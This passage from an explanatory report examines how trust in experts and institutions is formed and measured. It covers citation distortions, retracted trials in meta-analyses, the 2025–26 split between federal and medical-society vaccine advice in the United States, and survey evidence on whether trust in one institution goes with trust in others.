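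Reputation also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who replied to an invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua judged the paper more mildly than those who had accepted without seeing a name. With this group included, Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. Huber and colleagues tested only one paper, in one field, with one very famous author. They also had no independent measure of the paper's quality, so although the name changed the verdict, the experiment can't show which verdict was right.

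### How citations can create authority

A scientist who reads that "it is known" that a protein causes a disease, followed by six references, will usually take the references as support without looking them up. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, looked them up for one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Some researchers believed that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscles. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper on this belief in PubMed, the main database of medical research, and mapped which papers cited which.

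He found 242 papers and 675 citations that dealt with the belief, and 220,553 citation paths that supported it. A path is a chain of citations from one paper to another, and a few papers can create many paths. Suppose that a paper cites three others, that each of those cites the same three older papers, and so on for ten steps. These 31 papers and 84 citations contain 59,049 paths from the newest paper to the oldest ones, and all of them end at the same three papers. If those three are wrong, the number of paths gives the belief no support. The papers that cite them are written by people in the same position as the followers of Goldman's guru, except that these followers are experts and may not know they are following anyone.

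Greenberg described three ways citations had given the belief more authority than the evidence justified. The first was citation bias, in which authors tended not to cite papers that refuted or weakened the belief. The second was amplification, in which papers without any data on the question cited the belief and so added to its apparent support. The third was invention, as when a paper proposed a hypothesis and later papers cited it as fact.

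Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014) examined the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while only two citations went to an article that questioned whether it worked. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traces two common figures about irrigation, one about food and the other about water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. Its method includes looking for citation chains that end in a document that does not contain the claim or states it without a source.

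Greenberg's method shows where support for a belief came from, but it can't show what the authors were thinking. Some may have read the critical papers and had good reasons to dismiss them. His study shows that experts can create the appearance of agreement without anyone committing fraud, but not how often this happens, because he chose a claim that he suspected was weak.

### What happens to a retracted trial

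When a journal retracts a paper, it announces that readers should no longer rely on the paper's findings. In medicine, a retraction can also matter to people who never read the paper, because specialists combine the results of similar trials in systematic reviews, and committees use those reviews to write guidelines, as in the chain behind the measles advice. The reviews usually combine results with a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives larger or more precise trials more influence.

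The VITALITY study, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), traced how later research had used retracted trials. The team found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch database and searched everything that had cited them. They found that 847 systematic reviews had used 312 of the trials, nearly a quarter, in their calculations. The team could exactly reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses in these reviews, and they recalculated the results without the retracted trials.

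| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The average effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Most of the meta-analyses reached roughly the same result without the retracted trials, usually because only one of their trials had been retracted. But the odds that the effect would change direction were 2.6 times higher for a meta-analysis of ten studies than for one of twenty or more. Results about harms also changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which is worrying because patients are often most anxious about side effects. In 5% of the meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so no evidence remained.

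One review compared two drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to have nausea than patients on granisetron. Without the 16 retracted trials, the remaining three showed no clear difference. All eight trials that the review used to judge whether droperidol causes dizziness were also retracted. A 2014 guideline by anaesthetists cited the review and stated that "the safety of antiemetics is well established". Another review combined four trials of two fertility drugs. Women who took letrozole produced an average of 0.4 fewer mature egg sacs than women who took clomiphene, but 0.2 more when the one retracted trial was excluded. A Canadian guideline that used this review advises doctors not to offer letrozole-type drugs on their own to couples with unexplained infertility.

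Xu and colleagues traced 68 reviews with such seriously altered results to 157 guidelines and similar documents. These documents used evidence from the reviews, but they did not necessarily give bad advice. The anaesthetists' guideline, for example, did not use the altered result on nausea. The Canadian committee may also have had other reasons for its advice, since the number of egg sacs is not the number of pregnancies. However, the number of affected documents could be higher, because the team searched only for guidelines in English and left out those that cited a retracted trial directly.

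Some of the reviewers could not have known about the retractions, since half came more than 21 months after the trial appeared and a quarter came after more than seven years. But 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials, which the reviewers could have discovered by checking a database. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5% corrected their reviews afterwards. These reviewers relied on the journals to have checked the trials, and guideline committees relied on the reviewers. Nobody in the chain was responsible for telling the others when a trial turned out to be unreliable.

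The problem may also be concentrated in a few people's work. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) links the VITALITY trials to authors who have had many papers retracted. The 30 researchers at the top of Retraction Watch's list have between 33 and 221 retractions each. When one author supplies several trials to the same meta-analysis, the trials aren't independent evidence, even if each reports different patients.

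### When distrust spreads to other researchers

If a retraction gives scientists a reason to doubt similar work, citations to that work should fall. In *Retractions* (2015), the economists Azoulay, Furman and colleagues tested this with more than 1,100 retracted papers. They compared citations to closely related papers, published before each retraction, with citations to control papers. The related papers lost between 5% and 10% of their yearly citations, and the loss lasted. Funding for the affected fields and the number of new papers in them also fell. This is positive spillover, measured by scientists' behavior rather than their survey answers.

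The drop was larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct than when it followed an honest mistake. The model of shared checks would not always lead us to expect this. If an honest mistake came from a contaminated cell line that several laboratories used, all their results would be suspect, whereas one person's invented data are little evidence of how neighbouring laboratories work. But an invented result may have seemed to confirm weak studies nearby, and in that case scientists would be right to trust those studies less once the fraud came out. Azoulay and colleagues think the evidence fits a different explanation, that scientists avoid a tainted field to protect their own reputations, which would mean they were not judging the related papers at all. The study could not rule out that scientists had instead learned that the field's foundations were weak.

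*The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by about 10% after a retraction. Famous scientists lost more than others, but only in cases of fraud or misconduct. Colleagues may have relied more on famous scientists' reputations, and so had more to revise. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found no such loss when scientists had reported the error themselves, which is reasonable because admitting a mistake is evidence of honesty.

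Penalties are harder to justify for people who had nothing to do with the misconduct. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens (2019) studied uninvolved past co-authors of scientists who had committed misconduct. Afterwards, other researchers cited these co-authors 8% to 9% less often than a comparison group, which Hussinger and Pellens attribute to stigma. A Bayesian might defend a small loss, since someone who worked closely with a fraudster may have used his data or learned his habits, but the citation figures cannot show how large a loss would be fair.

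Status protects some scientists when a paper they co-authored is retracted. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined citations to the co-authors' earlier work. Eminent co-authors lost few citations, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. An eminent scientist has a long record that outweighs one bad paper, whereas readers know little about a less eminent co-author apart from the retracted paper.

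Scientists may penalise innocent colleagues yet keep using retracted trials because they notice scandals without effort but have to search to find out whether a particular trial has been retracted.

### When federal and professional vaccine advice split

Experts sometimes have to choose openly between two authorities. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommends vaccines on the advice of an outside committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. From 1995, the committee, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Academy of Family Physicians agreed on a single schedule for children, so a family doctor could follow all three without deciding which was most reliable.

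In May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the CDC would stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and chose new ones. In August the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the vaccine for all children from six months to just under two years old, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended it in pregnancy. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, leaving the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC, which had advised vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, reduced that number to 11. The academy then published its own schedule, which kept most of the vaccines that the CDC no longer advised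 for all children, and other medical societies endorsed it.

Specialists in these societies were in a better position than the parent to judge the CDC's new advice. Their dependence on the agency was translucent, since they could read the trials themselves and compare the advice with evidence they already knew. They also knew that the committee's membership had changed completely, which gave them a reason to expect its advice to change whether or not the evidence had. A family doctor without time to read the trials had to rely on indirect signs, such as how many societies agreed. That agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because the societies' opinions were not fully independent. Many of the societies draw on the same specialists, and a University of Minnesota project had reviewed the evidence partly to help them write their recommendations.

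Kennedy also appealed to one of Goldman's tests, which is whether experts have interests that could bias them. He said he replaced the committee because its members had conflicts of interest, and he accused the pediatricians' academy of being influenced by donations from vaccine makers. A doctor could reasonably give some weight to such donations. But she would also need to ask whether the new committee members had commitments of their own, and whether the recommendations matched the trial results, which donations cannot change.

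Individual doctors and pharmacists were not always free to choose which authority to follow. Many states allowed pharmacists to give only the vaccines that the federal committee recommended, and in late August 2025 the pharmacy chain CVS began requiring prescriptions for Covid-19 vaccines in some states and did not offer them in others. In September, Pennsylvania's pharmacy board voted to let pharmacists follow the medical societies' recommendations as well. California passed a law that used the federal recommendations of 1 January 2025 as a baseline and let its health department depart from them on the societies' advice. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of northeastern states did something similar. The main association of health insurers said its members would keep covering all vaccines on the federal list of 1 September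 2025 until the end of 2026, so most patients could follow the older advice without having to pay. By the end of January 2026, more than twenty states had said they would no longer follow the CDC on at least some childhood vaccines.

In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced that he wanted to end all school vaccine requirements, although the CDC had not advised this.

Legislators and health officials in these states began relying on the medical societies instead of the CDC, but this does not mean that they came to trust the societies more. They may have trusted the societies just as much before, when the CDC gave the same advice and nobody had to choose. The societies' statements also show only what their leaders recommended, not what doctors told parents. Politics may also have played a part, since Democrats governed most of the states that broke with the CDC. Their officials'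 decisions would have looked the same whether they were following the evidence or rejecting advice from an administration they opposed.

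## Surveys: do people who trust one institution trust the others?

The state officials who stopped following the CDC showed whom they relied on, but not how much they trusted anyone. Survey researchers ask people directly how much they trust an institution. Many surveys cover several institutions with the same respondents, so they can show whether a parent who doubts the health agency is likely to doubt universities and newspapers too.

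### How much people trust institutions now

Every June, Gallup asks about 1,000 American adults how much confidence they have in a list of institutions. According to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, an average of 27% in 2026 had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the 14 institutions it has rated every year since 1993, one point above the record low of 2023. The table gives some of the 2026 results.

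| Institution | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 61% | 88% | 42% |
| Higher education | 38% | 23% | 50% |
| Medical system | 28% | 30% | 26% |
| Supreme Court | 27% | 52% | 12% |
| Public schools | 27% | 16% | 35% |
| Presidency | 27% | 74% | 4% |
| Newspapers | 17% | 10% | 23% |
| Television news | 14% | 7% | 17% |

Confidence in higher education fell from 57% in 2015 to 36% in 2023 and has recovered very little since. Gallup finds more trust in the news media when it asks a different question. In 2025, 28% of Americans said they had at least "a fair amount" of trust in the mass media to give full, accurate and fair news, according to Fox News' *American trust in media reaches record low in new Gallup poll*. That was still the lowest figure in about 50 years of asking. People probably find it easier to answer "a fair amount" than "quite a lot", which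 would explain some of the difference.

Americans have much more confidence in scientists than in any of these except the military. Kikuchi reports that 77% have "a fair amount" of confidence or more that scientists will serve the public's interests, down from 87% in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Business leaders and elected officials rank lower.

The largest source outside the United States is the Wellcome Global Monitor, for which Wellcome (2026) drew on interviews with more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. According to Dementia Researcher's summary, *Wellcome Global Monitor 2026* (2026), 77% of people in the 108 countries that took part in all three rounds trusted science "a lot" or "some" in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025. The share who trusted scientists "a lot" rose from 34% to 43%, then fell to 32%. In 2025, 39% had "a lot" of trust in doctors and nurses, 26% in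 national governments and 17% in journalists. The United States is an exception to the general decline. In *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, Salisbury (2026) points out that 52% of people there trust science a lot, twice the figure for all 140 countries.

GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* (2026), a summary of international polling, reports that trust in national governments, companies, charities, the United Nations, and science and academia all fell between 2024 and 2025. This shared decline does not show that the same people lost trust in all of them.

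Averages like these limit how closely people's ratings of different institutions can match. About 50% of British adults trust scientists in their country a lot, but only 14% trust the national government a lot, so at least 36% must trust scientists a lot and the government less. The two ratings could still be strongly correlated, because the people who trust the government most could also be the ones who trust scientists most. Measuring the correlation requires asking the same people about both.

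### Factor analysis, step by step

Factor analysis starts with the correlation between people's trust ratings for each pair of institutions. The researcher supposes that a single hidden tendency to trust lies behind all the ratings and gives each institution a loading, which is the correlation between people's ratings of that institution and their position on the hidden tendency. If nothing else connects two institutions, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 should produce a correlation of 0.45. A computer finds the loadings whose products come closest to the real correlations. If some pairs are still correlated much more strongly than their loadings predict, the researcher adds another hidden tendency for those institutions and fits the loadings again.

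The psychologist James Liu and his colleagues published the Global Trust Inventory in 2018. It has 21 questions about trust in people and organisations, from neighbours to oil companies, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. About 11,900 people answered them in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Estonia, Germany, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Liu's team found that the answers grouped into seven factors. One of these, which the team calls "knowledge producers", consists of scientists and universities. The inventory has no question about the news media.

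*A network analysis of global trust across 11 democratic countries* gives the correlations between the seven factors. Those for scientists and universities are all positive.

| Trust in scientists and universities, correlated with trust in | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Neighbours, own ethnic group and fellow citizens | 0.57 |
| Courts, elections, the tax system and surveillance agencies | 0.47 |
| Police and military | 0.44 |
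| Banks, the stock market, multinational and oil companies | 0.41 |
| Family and friends | 0.37 |
| National and local government and the president | 0.36 |

So people who trust scientists more also tend to trust the police and the banks more. A single tendency to trust could nearly produce these figures for four of the groups. The predictions below use loadings of 0.90 for the courts and similar bodies, 0.76 for the police and military, 0.75 for banks and companies, and 0.55 for scientists and universities.

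| Pair | Actual correlation | Predicted by one tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Courts etc. and police | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Courts etc. and banks | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Police and banks | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Courts etc. and scientists | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Police and scientists | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Banks and scientists | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The other groups fit the idea of one tendency less well. Elected government would need a loading of about 0.82 to match its correlation with the courts. That loading predicts correlations of 0.62 with the police and 0.45 with scientists, but the actual correlations are 0.52 and 0.36. Trust in one's community fits even less well. One tendency would give it a correlation of 0.38 with trust in scientists, but the actual correlation is 0.57.

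Even where a single tendency to trust institutions fits the data, it explains only part of why some people trust scientists more than others do. The square of a loading is the share of the differences between people that the tendency accounts for. This share is 81% for the courts and similar bodies, but only 30% for scientists and universities. Most of the differences in people's trust in scientists are therefore unrelated to how much they trust institutions in general.

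### One kind of trust or several

The political scientist Marc Hooghe argued in 2011 that there is basically only one form of political trust. According to Schneider's *Can We Trust Measures of Political Trust?* (2016), Hooghe's evidence was that British citizens did not distinguish between members of parliament, governing parties, opposition parties and the head of state, however educated or politically sophisticated they were. But these are all part of politics, so the result doesn't show whether people who distrust politicians also distrust judges or scientists.

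Schneider tested a wider list of institutions, using a 2010 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in which about 38,000 people in 35 European and former Soviet countries rated institutions from 1 to 5. In most countries, ratings of government, parliament, parties, the police, the armed forces and the courts did not form a single dimension. Ratings of the police and armed forces tended to move together, somewhat separately from ratings of politicians. Ratings of regional and local government often did the same. A model with a separate dimension for courts and police fitted the answers less well than her other models, although many researchers had expected such a dimension because both institutions are supposed to be impartial.

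These dimensions were much more separate in some countries than in others. Trust in the police and armed forces correlated with trust in political institutions at only 0.33 in Italy, but at 0.81 in Uzbekistan. Political trust accounted for about 20% of the differences in trust in the courts in Britain (a loading of 0.45) and 74% in Azerbaijan (0.86). Schneider's explanation is that people in many former Soviet states do not think the courts are independent of the government. If those people are right, it is reasonable for them to treat the courts and the government as one institution.

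Her results also give reason for caution in comparing countries, because an average of "trust in institutions" may measure something different in Tajikistan than in Sweden. Only one of her main models worked well enough to compare correlations across all 35 countries, and it covered only the government, parliament, parties and local government. For the others she had to leave out between 6 and 14 countries, mostly former Soviet states, in some cases because data were missing.

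Network analysis deals with the same correlations in another way. It asks whether two kinds of trust still go together among people who are alike in every other kind of trust. The simplest version takes account of one other kind at a time. If a and b are the two kinds and c is the one to hold constant, the partial correlation is

(r_ab − r_ac × r_bc) ÷ √((1 − r_ac²) × (1 − r_bc²))

Trust in scientists correlates at 0.47 with trust in the courts and similar bodies. Trust in the community correlates at 0.57 with trust in scientists and at 0.62 with trust in the courts, and holding it constant reduces the 0.47 correlation to 0.17. Holding trust in the courts constant reduces the correlation between trust in scientists and trust in the community only from 0.57 to 0.41.

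The network study does this for all seven kinds of trust at once and drops the weakest links. It finds one cluster of political trust and one of social trust. Trust in scientists and universities is connected to trust in the community but not to trust in political institutions, and its connections to the rest are the weakest of the seven. Trust in the courts and similar bodies has the strongest connections in every country except the United States, where trust in the police and military has slightly stronger ones. People who trust elected government generally trust the police and military too (a correlation of 0.52), but among people with the same trust in the courts and everything else, those who trust elected government more trust the police and military slightly less.

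This network cannot show how trust would change after a scandal. The researchers speculate that trust spreads from the courts and police to the community, but they interviewed each person only once and acknowledge that this cannot show what causes what. A link between two kinds of trust might also come from something the inventory did not ask about, such as religion.

The most recent evidence for a general trust factor comes from *A general factor for trust?* (Mancini, Moroney and Howieson, 2025), which surveyed 588 adults about several dimensions of trust in institutions and in other people. A model with many separate but correlated factors fitted best, but models that included a general factor also fitted very well, and in one of them every question loaded significantly on that factor. The general factor was more convincing for trust in people than for trust in institutions. The study is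 also less relevant to spillover than its title suggests, because it mainly concerns whether the dimensions of trust are distinct. Someone who thinks an agency is competent and therefore honest would contribute to this kind of general factor without having any opinion of another agency.

Model fit alone cannot settle the dispute. When three factors all correlate with one another, adding a general factor above them does not change the fit, because its three loadings describe the same three correlations. The results also depend on which questions a survey asks. A survey with five questions about politicians and one about scientists cannot find a science factor, since a factor is what several questions have in common. Much of the disagreement between Hooghe and his critics seems to come from using different lists of questions. One factor is usually enough for a list of politicians, but not for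 a list that runs from family to oil companies. The correlations are mostly positive in both cases, and that is what needs explaining.

### Why the ratings go together

There are at least four explanations, and each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting disposition | A person's ratings are all fairly high or all fairly low, and stay so for years | Interview the same people repeatedly |
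| Shared performance | Ratings go together most where institutions really share leaders, money or procedures | Compare countries, or compare ratings with independent measures of performance |
| Party identity | Ratings change when power changes hands, and some pairs of institutions correlate negatively | Compare supporters of each party before and after an election |
| Answering style | Even unrelated questions correlate, because some people always choose high numbers | Include an invented institution, or make people rank institutions instead of rating them |

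Answering style, such as a habit of choosing high numbers, could produce a general factor even if nobody had a general attitude of trust. The Global Trust Inventory allows a rough estimate of this effect. The lowest correlation among its seven factors is 0.21, between trust in family and friends and trust in banks and companies. If the habit affected all the questions equally, it would raise every correlation, including this one, so it probably contributes no more than about 0.2 to any of them. That estimate would be too low if the people who trust their families most really do tend to distrust banks, or if most people rate their families so highly that the habit makes no difference to their answer. In authoritarian countries, people may also be afraid to say what they think of those in power, as Schneider mentions. If some respondents praise every state body out of caution and others are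 frank, the ratings of all these bodies will be correlated.

Data from the same 35 countries give some support to the shared-performance explanation. People link the courts and the police with politicians more closely in places where politicians probably control the courts and the police. Disposition is a hard way to explain this, because it would have to differ in kind between countries such as Azerbaijan and Britain. The Wellcome results also fit the shared-performance explanation, though less decisively. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) reports that 26% of people trust science a lot, compared with 43% of those who have a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics. People who live comfortably are about twice as likely to trust science a lot as people who struggle financially (39% against 20%). Good hospitals may give people a reason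 to trust the science behind their treatments, or contented people may rate everything more highly. Philippa Michael of Wellcome told SciDev.Net, the news service that wrote the article, that the survey shows where trust has fallen but not why.

If party identity shapes trust, some correlations between institutions should be negative, which a general disposition to trust would not predict. In the Gallup table, Republicans have much more confidence than Democrats in the military and much less in higher education. If everyone belonged to one of the two parties, the parties were equal in size, and people's views of different institutions were unrelated within each party, party alone would produce a correlation of +0.21 between confidence in the military and in the Supreme Court, −0.14 between the military and higher education, and +0.05 between higher education and newspapers. The last is very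 small because both parties think poorly of newspapers.

Across the Inventory's 11 countries, trust in scientists and universities has a correlation of +0.44 with trust in the police and military, so party identity cannot be the main reason for the correlation. In the United States, party identity must lower the correlation, and any general tendency to trust would have to outweigh that effect.

The clearest sign that party matters comes from changes of president. Between 2024 and 2025, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, Democrats' confidence in the presidency fell by 58 points to 3%, according to Deseret News (2025). Their confidence also fell by 16 points in the police and 21 points in the military, but it rose to 44% in public schools and 61% in higher education. A lasting disposition or a habit of answering could not alone explain these changes, and a general mood could not alone explain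 why confidence rose in some institutions while it fell in others. Performance is also an unlikely explanation, because neither the police nor the schools can have changed that much in a year. However, Gallup interviews new people each time, so some of the change could come from a shift in who identified as a Democrat.

A trusting disposition is the hardest of the four to test, because it would show up mainly in how stable people's answers are, and most surveys interview each person only once. Interviewing the same people repeatedly lets researchers separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. If the parent just has a trusting disposition, her ratings of the agency and the university will both be high in every round, but a drop in one will not go with a drop in the other. If trust transfers, or if both ratings respond to the same news, they will drop together.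 The network study cites work by Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen, who followed people over time and found that trust in state institutions was linked to later trust in other people. That counts against the view that all trust is fixed by temperament, but it concerns trust in strangers, not in a second institution.

Whether trust spreads from one institution to another depends largely on why the ratings are correlated. If the correlation comes from disposition or answering style, a scandal at a university need not affect trust in the health agency, even if the two ratings are closely related. If it comes from party identity, a party leader who turns against universities might also change supporters' views of scientists and journalists.

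### From national institutions to the European Union and the United Nations

Few people know much about the European Parliament or the United Nations at first hand, so they are good places to look for trust carried over from elsewhere. In 2011, the political scientists Jordi Muñoz, Mariano Torcal and Eduard Bonet used the European Social Survey to compare two possibilities. The first, congruence, is that people who trust their national institutions also trust the European Parliament. The second, compensation, is that people who distrust their national institutions look to Europe for something better.

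They found that within a country, people who trusted national institutions more also trusted the European Parliament more. But people in countries whose institutions worked well and were widely trusted tended to trust the European Parliament less. An invented example with three people in each of two countries shows how both can be true.

| | National parliament | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
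| Country A, first person | 6 | 3 |
| Country A, second person | 7 | 4 |
| Country A, third person | 8 | 5 |
| Country B, first person | 2 | 5 |
| Country B, second person | 3 | 6 |
| Country B, third person | 4 | 7 |

Within each country the correlation is +1. But country A has higher average trust than country B in its own parliament (7 against 3) and lower average trust in the European one (4 against 6). Pooling all six people therefore gives a correlation of −0.48. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that people who trust their own parliament distrust the European one, which is false in both countries.

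This kind of compensation resembles negative spillover, but it is a difference between countries, not a change in anyone's trust. Countries with trusted institutions differ from others in many ways. For example, they are often richer and pay more into the European Union's budget than they get back, which might lower their citizens' trust in the European Parliament regardless of what they think of their own parliament.

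In 2013, Eelco Harteveld, Tom van der Meer and Catherine de Vries compared three reasons people might trust the European Union: they judge that it performs well, they identify with Europe, or they extrapolate from their trust in national institutions. Extrapolation was by far the strongest, which suggests that trust in the European Union depends rather little on the Union itself. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg found a similar connection between confidence in national institutions and confidence in the United Nations. They later argued that the connection arises partly because people who generally trust others tend to have more confidence in both.

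If people extrapolate, a national scandal should lower trust in the United Nations, mostly among people who know little about the United Nations. The parent in the earlier calculations likewise lost much less trust in the agency when she already knew its record. If general trust in others explains the connection, the scandal need not affect trust in the United Nations. A correlation between the two ratings fits both explanations equally well.

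People hold some view of international bodies as a group, even if they also carry over some of their trust or distrust from national institutions. Schneider cites a 2014 study by Stéfanie André, also based on the European Social Survey, in which trust in the European Parliament and the United Nations, trust in politicians and parliaments, and trust in the police and the legal system formed separate dimensions.

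### What a general factor leaves out

A 2025 study by Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries, covering 1958 to 2019. It found that in democracies, trust in parliaments, governments and parties has generally fallen in recent decades, while trust in the police, the civil service and the legal system has been stable or has risen. If a single tendency to trust governed all of these, a fall in it would have lowered trust in every institution, in proportion to the loadings.

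Gallup's American figures diverge in a similar way, though with a different list of winners.

| Confidence in | 1998 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small business | 57% | 67% |
| Military | 64% | 61% |
| Organised labour | 26% | 26% |
| Police | 58% | 45% |
| Medical system | 40% | 28% |
| Church or organised religion | 59% | 33% |
| Newspapers | 33% | 17% |
| Television news | 34% | 14% |
| Congress | 28% | 9% |

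A general factor can exist even when average confidence in different institutions moves apart, so it is a poor guide to change. In 1998, people with confidence in Congress also tended to have confidence in small business, but confidence in the two did not fall together afterward.

A general factor also misses a second kind of change, a shift in which party trusts scientists more. Americans' trust in scientists has been high and fairly stable for half a century compared with their trust in other institutions. But *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did fifty years ago, and that Democrats now trust them substantially more. In Pew's figures, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Other differences have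 hardly changed. Women, Black Americans, rural and religious people and those without a degree trusted scientists less then and still do.

Republicans may have come to trust scientists less, perhaps because their leaders criticised scientists. But a gap like this can also open because people change parties. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, 50 of whom trust scientists. If 15 Democrats who distrust scientists swap parties with 15 Republicans who trust them, 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans will trust scientists. That is a 30-point gap, though nobody's trust has changed. Yearly polls that survey different people each time can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and both very likely contributed.

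The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Seyd concludes that trust in scientists has polarised in some countries but not more widely. Salisbury quotes an analysis by the news site STAT that compared religious and non-religious people on whether science benefits most people in their country. The gap between the two groups averaged 5 points across high-income countries but was 24 points in the United States.

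Britain may be starting to follow. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) reports a King's College London survey of 4,262 adults, which the polling company YouGov carried out in May 2026 with the charity Sense about Science. Among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, 32% felt that scientists were on the side of people like them. The figure was 50% for Conservatives, 60% for Labour supporters and 71% for Greens, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’*. Half of Reform supporters thought that scientists were "in cahoots" with politicians and business, compared with 27% of the public, which suggests that some Reform supporters see all three as a single group. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) adds that the political divide is widest over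 climate researchers.

In the same survey, trust in scientists varied with their field and employer. Overall, 63% of adults rated their trust in scientists at seven or more out of ten, compared with 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for those in private companies. So at least 29% of adults would give scientists in general a high rating but not company scientists, who may well have the same training and use the same methods. Duffy and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on whether people think scientists are experts than on whose side they think scientists are on.

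These lower marks could be a kind of trust transfer, in which people who distrust companies or the government extend that distrust to whoever works there. They could also be a judgment about interests, of the sort Goldman recommends to novices. Many respondents do seem to think about interests. Research Agenda reports that 46% agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders don't like, and only 16% disagreed. The survey's results by employer do not distinguish these explanations, but a comparison within the sample might. If people extend their distrust of the employer to its scientists, those who trust the government should rate its scientists about as highly as any others. If people are thinking about who pays for the research, even those who trust the government should rate its scientists somewhat lower, at least on subjects where the government has something to lose.

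## Surveys: does trust go with what people believe?

Surveys mostly find that people who trust an institution are more likely to believe what it tells them, but the link is often modest and varies with the institution and the belief.

A correlation between trust and belief is easier to picture as a gap between two groups. Suppose half of all people trust a health agency and half of all people accept a vaccine. If the correlation between the two is 0.10, 55% of those who trust the agency accept the vaccine, compared with 45% of those who don't. At 0.30, the figures are 65% and 35%.

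### Trust in science and vaccines

Most of the evidence on vaccines comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Across 67 studies from its first year and a half, with nearly 1.5 million observations, trust in governments and other public authorities had an average correlation of 0.10 with vaccination, usually measured by whether people said they were willing to have the vaccine. The average correlation with following rules such as social distancing was 0.11. Of the 426 estimates in these studies, 334 allowed for other factors that might explain the link. The strength of the link depended on whom people trusted.

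| Trust in | Correlation with vaccination | Correlation with following the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Public health authorities | 0.18 | 0.06 (may be zero) |
| Government | 0.07 | 0.12 |

If people were split into two equal groups, one with more trust and one with less, their vaccination rates would differ by 18 points for trust in health authorities and 7 points for trust in government. We would expect roughly this if people listen to each body on its own subject, since health authorities advise on vaccines and governments make the rules. About half of the estimates came from Europe and none from Africa, and nearly all relied on what people said about themselves.

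Kopasz, Papp and Zsigmond (2026) point out in *Trust in science, knowledge and risk perception as predictors of COVID-19 vaccination* that many studies link some form of trust to vaccination, but few measure trust in science itself. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Jackson (2021) did measure it in *Trust in science, social consensus, and vaccine confidence*, using answers that the Wellcome Global Monitor collected from more than 120,000 people in 126 countries in 2018, before the pandemic. People who trusted science more were more confident about vaccination. People in countries with high average trust in science were also more confident than people elsewhere who trusted science equally.

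Sturgis and his co-authors also looked at how much people within a country agreed about trusting science. Two countries can have the same average trust of 7 out of 10 if everybody answers 7 in one, while half answer 10 and half answer 4 in the other. In countries where people largely agreed that science was trustworthy, a person's own trust in science was more closely linked to their confidence in vaccines. Perhaps a parent who trusts science still hesitates to vaccinate her child when half of her neighbours advise against it. But countries where people agree about science may also have better clinics, and a comparison between countries can't easily separate the effects of agreement from those of better clinics.

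*Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link* found larger associations, measuring trust in scientists and attitudes to vaccines on scales from 0 to 1. Compared with the lowest possible trust, the highest went with scores 0.50 higher for belief in vaccines, 0.61 higher for support for vaccination policies and 0.44 lower for worry. Thinking that scientists agreed about vaccines was also strongly correlated with favourable attitudes, especially among people who trusted scientists, but the study found no evidence that it caused them.

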